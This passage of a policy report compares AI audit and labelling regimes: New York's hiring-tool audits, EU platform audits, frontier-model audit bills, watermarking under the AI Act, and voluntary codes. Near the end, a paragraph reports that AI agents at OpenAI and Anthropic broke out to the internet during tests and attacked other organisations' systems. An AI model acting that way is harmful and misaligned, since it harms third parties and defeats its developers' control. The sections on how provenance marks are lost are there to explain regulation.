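Wright and colleagues mainly emphasize employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. The Comptroller's findings suggest that poor checking is a separate cause, because auditors applying the same definition found many more problems at the 32 companies. Better checking has limits, though, because an official who finds no audit on an employer's website still has to learn from its internal procedures how much weight it gives the software's score.

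The city could narrow this gap by making every large employer file a short statement each year, even if it uses no covered tool. Failing to file would then be a violation, and officials could investigate false statements. Some of the burden would fall on employers that use no such tool, but ticking a box takes little work compared with an audit.

A public register would solve the smaller problem of finding published audits. The city keeps no central collection, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a copy. A register would let researchers follow a tool from year to year and job seekers compare employers, but it would include only employers that had disclosed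 their audits.

Another difficulty is that the law binds employers, while the companies that sell the tools hold most of the data. Most employers rent the software, and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's training data or how the model works. The city regulates employers within its borders but has little power over a software company in another state. Colorado's AI law, since repealed, would have placed duties on both developers and the companies using their products.

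Requiring vendors to have their tools audited could be efficient because one vendor may serve thousands of employers, so a single audit could cover far more hiring decisions. For the same reason, regulators might do better to pursue the suppliers of cookie banners than individual websites. But a hiring tool can behave differently with each employer's applicants, so the vendor would have to publish separate figures for its larger customers. Those customers would probably resist this.

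The law's drafters also expected job seekers to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which would push employers towards fairer tools. This makes job seekers the counterpart in the five conditions of use. But even with a better register, someone who needs work and has found and understood the report is unlikely to turn down a vacancy over an impact ratio of 0.75.

These causes are hard to rank from one city's experience because all of them were present from the first day. The definition probably does the most damage, since it limits what fixing the others can achieve. It is also the hardest to fix, because a definition that covered any score, however little weight it had, would bring in many harmless tools, and employers could still argue about what counts as a score.

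### New York's new enforcement team

The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and its enforcement agency changed considerably in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

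Law firms have a commercial reason to warn of stricter enforcement, and the same advice also covers subscriptions, hidden fees and personalised prices, which compete for the agency's attention. In August the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described the New York law under the heading "Enforcement Gaps". A published penalty against an employer that other employers regard as a peer would be a better sign of change.

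With an analytics team, the agency could use software to scan employers' careers pages for audits instead of reviewing 32 by hand. Researchers have already checked a quarter of a million websites for cookie banners this way. The agency could then write to large employers with no posted audit and ask which tools they use. This would raise the chance of a penalty without any new law, but employers would still be the first to decide whether the law covers their tools.

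New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study counts how many employers use the tools, it could provide the number still needed to calculate the uptake rate.

### Platforms that cannot exempt themselves

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission decides which online platforms and search engines must be audited. It designates those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It named the first 19 in April 2023, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Zalando and Amazon each challenged their designation, and the EU's General Court ruled against both in 2025. In New York, by contrast, an employer can decide privately with its lawyer whether it needs an audit.

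Each designated platform must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to its data and premises. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information. The first reports appeared in late 2024. Anyone can compare them with the Commission's list of designated platforms and see whether one is missing, so null compliance cannot arise. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, which for a large platform can be billions of euros.

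These audits are hard to do well because some of the duties they cover are vague. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a searchable archive of its adverts. But a platform must also take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to elections, public health and children's wellbeing, among other things. There is no equivalent of the impact ratio for any of these, so two competent auditors could examine the same recommendation system and disagree about whether the platform had done enough.

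The grades do little to help readers compare platforms. An auditor gives an overall opinion of positive, positive with comments or negative, and one negative finding makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that fails a single minor duty therefore gets the same grade as one that fails a dozen, and readers have to read a report of several hundred pages to tell them apart.

Platforms also choose their auditors. EU rules forbid fees that depend on the result and limit how long a platform can keep the same auditor, but an audit firm that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The Commission still has to do its own investigations. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaches that included shortcomings in its advert archive. X was already required to undergo yearly audits, so the requirement alone did not make it comply.

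The comparison with New York is imperfect because the Commission has only a few dozen very large services to watch, while New York has to deal with employers of every size. Designating each employer by name would be impractical, but the city could require a declaration from those with more than a certain number of staff.

### Audits of frontier AI models

American lawmakers are now considering audits for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Few companies can build these models, and most of those companies are well known, so it should be much easier than it was in New York to tell who is covered. The main disputes are about who may carry out the audits and what happens when an audit finds problems.

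A House draft from June 2026 would require large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to obtain a form of outside audit. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license and oversee the "independent verification organizations" involved. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would also set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators.

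Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been circulating a different bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. The table compares the draft with the two laws already in force.

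| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | An independent auditor, without a licence | An independent organisation with proven expertise | An evaluator that registers and certifies itself |
| Who pays | The employer | The platform | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Pass mark | None | Positive or negative opinion on each duty | None set by the government |
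| After a bad result | Job seekers may go elsewhere | The platform must respond, and the Commission may fine it | The evaluator reports imminent risks within 72 hours, and the government may go to court |

Critics expect evaluators under the Anthropic draft to compete by being undemanding. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that they will offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Developers could have a strong incentive to choose lenient evaluators. Suppose two evaluators both satisfy the law, but the strict one charges $3 million and takes six weeks, while the lenient one charges $1 million and takes one week. If each week of delay costs the developer $5 million in lost sales, the strict evaluation costs $33 million in total and the lenient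 one $6 million.

TRUSTe's privacy seal is a discouraging precedent because TRUSTe also depended on fees from the companies it assessed. But the incentives would be somewhat different for AI, since a developer may want a demanding evaluator if its customers insist on one or its own staff are worried about the model. Evaluators would also have a legal duty to report imminent dangers. However, an evaluator that runs few tests will find few dangers to report, and the draft sets no minimum number or kind of tests.

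The draft would also make it hard for the government to act on evaluators' findings. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

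Anthropic has some reason to want such limits. Hashim, a critic of the bill, sees it as the work of a company that a "capricious" executive branch has already targeted. An official who can withdraw evaluators' licences could also use that power to favour one developer or punish another. Requiring the government to prove its case in court protects against this, but it takes time, and there may be little time if the danger is imminent.

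Licensing under the FRONTIER Act also raises the risk that audits never start, because a federal office would first have to write the criteria, examine applicants and grant licences, and it might be late. The Cyber Trust Mark programme for connected devices has certifiers with conditional approval but no final requirements for them to certify against. Under the Anthropic draft, evaluators could start much sooner because they would only need to register, but there is more risk that their audits would find little.

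Congress could reduce both risks by letting registered evaluators begin at once and adding standards later, as people learn which tests are useful. The Anthropic draft would prevent this because, according to Hashim, it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. It would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so only Congress could tighten the rules. This is a serious weakness because testing methods go out of date within months.

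Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company's head of federal affairs suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape control.

States have continued with their own plans. A bill before the Massachusetts senate would make developers hire independent evaluators to look for catastrophic risks every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The short interval makes sense because a yearly audit could miss several generations of models. But it would triple the number of evaluations, and there may not be enough qualified people to do them. If Congress overrides state laws on outside evaluation, the Massachusetts requirement might never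 take effect.

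## Labels on AI-generated content

A label on an AI-generated picture has to stay with the picture as it passes through other companies' software and websites. An employer's bias audit, by contrast, stays on the employer's website, where anyone who finds the page can read it.

Suppose someone uses an image app to make a realistic picture of a flooded town and posts it on a social network. For a label to be useful, the app has to mark the file, and the mark has to survive saving, cropping and uploading. The network then has to check for the mark and show a notice, and people scrolling past have to see and understand it.

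Losses at these steps multiply. Suppose apps mark 60 per cent of AI pictures, half of the marks survive the upload, and networks display a label for half of the marks that survive. All three rates are invented. The share of AI pictures that reach viewers with a label is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

or 15 per cent. If a law made every app mark its pictures, the share would rise only to 25 per cent. If networks instead had to keep and display every mark, it would rise to 60 per cent.

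### Marks and how they disappear

A visible label is a word or logo inside the picture or a notice beside it. Anyone can read it without special software, but a user can crop out a logo, and a notice beside the picture stays behind when someone copies the picture to another site.

Metadata is text stored in the file with the picture, such as the date or the name of the AI tool. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), wrote a standard for signing it. These records, called Content Credentials, carry the AI company's digital signature, which fails verification if someone later alters the picture or the record.

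The signature cannot stop anyone from deleting the whole record, which leaves an ordinary file. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that the download button in OpenAI's Sora keeps a video's credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produces a copy without them. Social networks also often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

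A watermark hides a signal in the content itself. In a picture, software changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that a detector can find but people cannot see. One method for text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, with a new division at each word. The model picks green words slightly more often, and a detector with the key counts them.

Text without a watermark should contain about 50 per cent green words. In a 200-word text, at least 130 green words would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 times, so that count is strong evidence of a watermark. In a 20-word text, at least 13 green words (the same 65 per cent share) would occur by chance about one time in eight. This type of watermark is therefore unreliable in short texts.

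A company can also keep fingerprints of everything its generator produces and compare suspicious files with them later. Nobody can strip these fingerprints from a file because the company stores them separately.

| Mark | Does it survive a screenshot? | Who can read it | Common way to lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Yes, if it is inside the picture | Anyone | Cropping |
| Signed metadata | No | Anyone with standard software | Uploading or re-saving |
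| Watermark | Usually | Whoever has the right detector | Heavy editing, or rewording a text |
| Fingerprint | Usually | Whoever has the database | Heavy editing |

### How many generators mark their pictures

The best count comes from *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025). The researchers tested 50 widely used image generators and made at least two pictures with each, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected the metadata, ran the available watermark detectors and read each company's documentation.

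A study of 50 image generators found machine-readable marks in 19, or 38 per cent. Five of these marked only some of their pictures, so 28 per cent of the generators marked them consistently. Nine generators added a visible label, but five of those let users avoid it by ticking a box or paying, leaving four (8 per cent) that did not.

| Type of generator | Tested | Machine-readable mark on at least some pictures | Visible label |
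|---|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model, such as ChatGPT | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App that connects to other companies' models | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Open model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App that does not disclose its model | 15 | 3 | 4 |

Many of the marks were also weak. Twelve of the 19 generators used metadata, and only five of those followed the C2PA standard. Eight used a watermark, including Google's Gemini, which also used metadata.

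The true number of marked pictures may have been higher, because Rijsbosch and colleagues could not detect watermarks that companies kept secret. How they saved some pictures may also have removed metadata. They did the study before any EU duty applied, so it gives a baseline and does not measure compliance. They have published their detection software, so a regulator could repeat the test cheaply.

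### What social networks do with the marks

In a test recorded in the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post uploaded an AI video carrying a C2PA-style marker to eight large social platforms. All eight stripped the marker. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, and it put the warning in the description, where few people would look.

Larger tests had somewhat better results. Over three weeks, the news outlet Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about 33 per cent.

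Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a later test of the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent. The simple average across the platforms is about 46 per cent. Platforms may have improved since the earlier test, but a different mix of generators could also explain the change.

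The mix matters because platforms read different formats. IPTC, which maintains a widely used metadata standard, gives examples in *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) from Indicator's later study, which it dates to March 2026. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI, which belongs to the same company, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest detected the C2PA metadata in OpenAI's images but missed it in Google's. Polish certification authorities had a similar problem with their fourteen file formats for signatures.

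When the marks fail, platforms depend largely on creators to disclose that they used AI. According to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), a TikTok video with audio that sounded like President Trump berating his Cabinet reached more than 3 million views within days without an AI label.

### The EU duty and who falls outside it

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own names, to mark AI-generated pictures, video, audio and text in a machine-readable way. They must also give people a way to detect the marks. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to comply, a grace period that has just ended. Nobody has to mark content generated before 2 August.

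Article 50 separately requires deployers, meaning businesses, public bodies and professionals that use AI systems, to label deepfakes visibly. A deepfake is an AI-made picture, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as politics or health, unless a competent person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

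An advertising agency that makes a deepfake of a celebrity has to label it, but a private person who makes one and posts it on social media does not. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the private person's post as an example of exempt personal use. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026) suggested that the draft guidelines might cover individuals who publish deepfakes on matters of public interest, but the final text offers little support for that reading.

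Platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers either. The guidelines "strongly" encourage them to preserve marks and help users detect AI content, but the AI Act does not require them to. The largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks from deepfakes, but these duties are vaguer than a duty to read and display a mark.

The app must add a mark to the picture of the flooded town, but the person posting the picture has no duty to label it. The AI Act also does not require the network to look for the mark, so the network can ignore it, much as websites ignored Do Not Track. The clearest obligation therefore covers the first step, while the tests of platforms found that many marks were lost at the later steps.

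### The code of practice on marking

The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, and no existing technique meets all four. Independent experts therefore wrote a voluntary code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026 and has since assessed as adequate. Companies that sign and follow it have a recognised way to show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

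Providers that sign must generally use at least two marking techniques, such as digitally signed metadata and a watermark, so that one may survive if the other is lost. Free-form text, which cannot carry metadata, needs only one, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Text under 200 tokens, about 150 words, needs no watermark.

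Signatories also promise not to deliberately remove existing marks from material that users put into their systems, and to forbid users from removing them. They must offer a detector, in principle free of charge. A fact-checker with a suspicious picture now has to upload it to one company's detector after another. IPTC (2026) reports that signatories must connect their detectors by 2 February 2027, for example by including a readable pointer in the content that identifies the right detector.

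These rules are therefore only partly ready. Garina points out that marks have no common benchmarks, so companies will at first rely largely on their own tests. One company might call its watermark robust because it survives compression, while another also tests for resistance to cropping and deliberate attacks.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the part for providers. They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, but also Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, so the total is a poor guide to how many image generators the code covers.

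Of the ten companies in the 2025 study that ran their own image models, only OpenAI and Google were on the November list. Midjourney, xAI, Stability AI and Adobe were among those missing. Companies can comply without signing, though, and Adobe's generator was the only one of the ten with both a machine-readable mark and a visible label. Regulators will probably ask non-signatories for more information about how they comply.

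### Platform duties in China and California

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on content that could mislead the public and hidden labels in the metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and add a notice when they find one. If the metadata has no label but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI, it describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

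The Chinese rules still let a company give a user a copy without the visible label, if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a record for at least six months. This gap helps designers who want a clean image to work on, but it also helps people who agree to label the copy and then don't.

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. An amendment in October 2025 delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. The Act covers picture, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must add a hidden disclosure to the content, offer users a visible one and provide a free detector. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

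From 1 January 2027, the same amendment requires large platforms to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users what they find and avoid knowingly removing it. The Act doesn't cover smaller generators, but a platform that installs software to read C2PA records can also read any that those generators attach.

California could therefore be a good test of the counterpart condition. If platforms have been the main obstacle, they should label far more marked content there in 2027 than in the March 2026 test. Some may also make the change outside California and apply it worldwide. Google did something similar after France forced it to add a "reject all" button, which it eventually offered across Europe.

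### Who gains from marking

Large companies have their own reasons to mark AI-generated content. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that many of them also run social networks or search engines, which fakes can pollute. Hidden marks also help developers filter AI output from their training data, which they need to do because models can get worse when trained on the output of other models.

A small app has little to gain from marking or labeling its pictures. Its customers may want pictures that pass for photographs, and a mark that makes a social network add a warning makes the pictures less valuable to them. Several apps in the study put a visible label on free pictures and made money by removing it for customers who disliked it enough to pay.

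The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so an app with yearly sales of €2 million faces a fine of at most €60,000. If, hypothetically, marking its pictures drove away customers who brought in 5 per cent of sales, compliance would cost €100,000 a year, more than paying the maximum fine annually. Authorities have other enforcement powers, but the owner of a small app may doubt that they will use them.

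Checking the hidden marks should be easy. An official can generate a picture, save it and run a detector. Unlike in New York, the official doesn't need to know a company's internal procedures. Acting on the result may be harder, since only three of the study's 40 generators outside Hugging Face had a provider listed in an EU country.

The visible labels that deployers must add are harder to check. An official who sees an unlabelled video has to suspect that AI made it, find out who published it and establish whether that person did so in a professional capacity. Anyone can complain to the authorities, but viewers who believe a video is real have no reason to complain about a missing label.

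### Generators that people run themselves

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but not to a model that lacks the other components of a system, such as a user interface. The Commission only encourages developers of such models to build marking into them.

A separate program adds many of the marks on pictures from open models after the picture is made, so users can skip that step. Apps often skip it too. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs provide watermarking software with some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no watermark in many apps that used these models. The five open models they tried through Hugging Face's standard interface produced no marks.

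Developers could instead train the watermark into the model, so removing it would take skill and effort. That would reach many apps at once, because a few developers supply the models that most apps use. Black Forest Labs has signed the EU code, which makes such a change somewhat more likely. Starting in 2027, California's amendment also bars sites that host models from knowingly offering generators that do not add the required disclosures.

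None of this affects copies of models that people have already downloaded. A person who wants to deceive can keep using an old model without a watermark, while ordinary users of ChatGPT or Gemini get marks automatically. The labels would then appear mostly on harmless pictures, and dangerous pictures would be more common among the unlabeled ones. This resembles the adverse selection that troubled privacy seals, except that here the people viewers most need to identify avoid the labels.

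### What viewers make of a missing label

People may treat unlabelled content as authentic once they get used to seeing labels. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect with fact-checkers' warnings, based on asking Americans which news headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines carried warnings, participants would consider sharing about 30 per cent of the false ones. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, participants would consider sharing 16 per cent of those, but 36 per cent of the false headlines without one.

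An AI label doesn't mean that content is false, since an AI-generated picture can illustrate a true story, but viewers sometimes take it that way. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) report experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. A "false" label lowered ratings about three times as much.

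A missing label should give little reassurance, as the rates in the flooded-town example show. Suppose AI generated 200 of the 1,000 pictures in someone's feed.

| Share of AI pictures with a label | AI pictures without a label | All pictures without a label | Chance that an unlabelled picture is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 15% | 170 | 970 | 18% |
| 60% | 80 | 880 | 9% |
| 95% | 10 | 810 | 1% |

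At a labelling rate of 15 per cent, a sensible viewer should trust an unlabelled picture only slightly more than before labelling began. The experiment with headlines suggests that viewers' trust could rise by more than that, in which case poor labelling may make them easier to fool with unlabelled fakes. Platforms could reduce this risk by telling users that many AI pictures have no label, though they would also be admitting that their labelling works badly.

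### What partial labelling can still do

Finding a mark is much better evidence of a picture's origin than finding none. A valid signature from an AI company is strong evidence that the company's generator made or altered the picture, whether or not other generators mark theirs. Investigators can use the signature even when ordinary viewers never see a label. NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, removed the visible marks from five pictures made by Google's image generator, and Google's Gemini chatbot still recognised all five. Five pictures are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a hidden mark can remain after the visible one is removed.

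A watermark detector will be more useful if more AI generators share the same watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among Google's partners in its work on transparency tools such as its SynthID watermark. A detector that covers several large generators saves fact-checkers time and gives platforms a better reason to install it, so the critical-mass problem that held back signing cards may be easier to overcome for watermarks.

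Platforms can also compare copies to identify AI-generated content that has lost its mark. Suppose a generator marks a fake video, ten people upload it and each upload has an even chance of keeping the mark. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one copy keeps it is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. The platform can then fingerprint that copy and label the other nine. In practice the chance would be lower, because people often repost the same stripped file. The method also works only if the platform looks for marks, which the AI Act does not require.

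## Voluntary codes, certificates and safe harbours for AI

The EU's code on labelling AI content and the Cross-Border Privacy Rules scheme are both voluntary. By mid-November, 266 organisations had signed the labelling code, while the privacy scheme had about 130 certified companies after well over a decade. Some of the gap is explained by signing a code being quicker than passing an assessment. But the labelling code also gives companies an easier way to show that they meet a legal duty, while the privacy certificate had long been of little benefit to them.

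### What companies get for volunteering

Voluntary AI schemes offer four main rewards. The table predicts uptake for each from the five conditions of use.

| Reward | Example | Predicted uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | High only if the promises cost little |
| Easier dealings with a regulator | EU code for general-purpose AI | High among companies that expect the regulator to act |
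| Access to contracts | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | High among suppliers to large organisations, low elsewhere |
| Protection from lawsuits | California's SB 813 | High among companies that fear large claims |

A good reputation is a weak reward for joining a voluntary scheme because few customers know which companies have signed which codes. Easier dealings with a regulator are worth more, but only to companies the regulator could otherwise punish. The law behind such a scheme is still mandatory, so the decision rule must again include the expected penalty, pF. Protection from lawsuits lowers L, the liability that certificates and published audits often raise.

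### The EU code for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of new models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

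Thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice on how to meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

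The share of providers that have signed depends on how many providers there are. In August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies about copyright. If those companies included all 22 signatories and there were no other providers, up to 73 per cent of providers would have signed. If they included none of the signatories, the share would be at most 42 per cent. Either figure is far above the rate for GDPR certificates. The signatories also include most of the leading Western developers.

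Meta is the main exception. It said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta later signed the labelling code, so it apparently objects to this code's contents, not to codes in general. No leading Chinese developer is on the list either. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, discusses their similar absence from the labelling code and describes companies caught between the EU's demands and possible Chinese restrictions on exporting advanced models.

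### What a signature is worth

The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and it promised to treat those with early gaps as acting in good faith. Companies that don't sign have to report what they do instead and explain why it is enough, for example by comparing their measures with the code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. The code may therefore still be used to judge companies that refuse to sign it.

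Signatories can also expect smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, leads a task force for signatories. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined it, and it first met in January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

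Suppose following the code costs a company €8 million a year, while not signing costs €5 million for its own measures and €2 million for extra paperwork. Signing then costs €1 million more. These costs are invented, but the actual maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks €300 million. Signing saves that company money on average if it lowers the chance of the maximum fine by more than a third of a percentage point. A small company with the same costs and a maximum fine of €15 million would need a reduction of almost seven points.

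Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published, but only the standard brings a presumption of conformity. If a developer signs the code and runs every test in it, and its model still causes a serious incident, the code is evidence in the developer's favour. But unlike a harmonised standard, it does not shift the burden of proof to the Commission.

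The difference makes sense, because the experts wrote the code in under a year and did not need the consensus that standards bodies seek. The code was meant as a stopgap, but no one had requested a replacement standard by October, so signatories may be without the presumption for years.

The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the EU. The Act does not specify what this would change. On the strictest reading, every provider would have to prove compliance by reference to the code, so signing would barely be voluntary.

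### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have signed the code or to be meeting the terms of its three chapters another way.

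Some companies did not get the questions on safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This could be the lighter treatment that signatories were promised, but Virkkunen did not name the companies. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal requests. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying.

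Companies that signed have still had security incidents and faced questions from the Commission. During tests in the summer, AI agents at two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

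Stanciuc reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. The legal basis is disputed, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

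Complex investigations take time, so four months of questions without a fine is not a sign of failure. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft procedure would help a small team by restarting the five-year limit on fines after any of six investigative steps, up to a total of ten years.

Verification may be the weaker point. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, a signatory could say it keeps its promises while doing little to keep them, much as websites sent Internet Explorer privacy codes that nobody compared with their conduct.

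The companies signed a year before the Commission could fine anyone, so the prospect of enforcement was apparently enough to persuade them. It may not be enough to keep them in, because a signatory can withdraw at any time.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

A company can also get its management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. The standard covers matters such as who is responsible for an AI system, how the company assesses the system's risks and effects on people, and how it corrects mistakes. The certifier samples records to see whether staff follow the company's own rules. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

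The certifier assesses the company's procedures, not the AI itself. A firm whose hiring tool rejects too many women could still pass if it had a sound process for finding such problems and followed it. The company also chooses which activities the certificate covers, which may be a single product team or the whole business, so the number of certificates is a poor measure of how much AI the standard applies to.

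Companies gain little legal benefit from following the standard. The European Commission does not accept it for compliance with its high-risk AI rules, and Colorado repealed the AI law that would have helped companies that follow the standard defend themselves.

The remaining incentive to get certified comes from contracts. Microsoft includes ISO/IEC 42001 certification in its supplier requirements for some AI services. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were among the early holders, and both sell to large organisations that question suppliers closely about security. If ISO/IEC 42001 follows the pattern of Cyber Essentials, most large suppliers will eventually have it, but few small firms will.

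ISO/IEC 42001 has one advantage that GDPR certificates lacked. It shares its basic structure with ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard that many buyers already ask for, so a certifier can assess both together. A supplier that already holds the older certificate pays less to add the new one, and its customers need only add a line to their questionnaires. But European buyers of high-risk systems may come to prefer EN 18286, the standard written for the AI Act, because it carries legal weight.

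### Safe harbours and private verifiers

A safe harbour gives companies a stronger reason to volunteer. The best-known AI proposal is California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The state's attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system later injured somebody or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even when the alleged facts are true.

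SB 813 stalled in the state senate in 2025. That September California enacted a different law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans but gives them no such defence. The House draft of June 2026, which Congress has not passed, also relies on licensed verifiers but would make audits compulsory.

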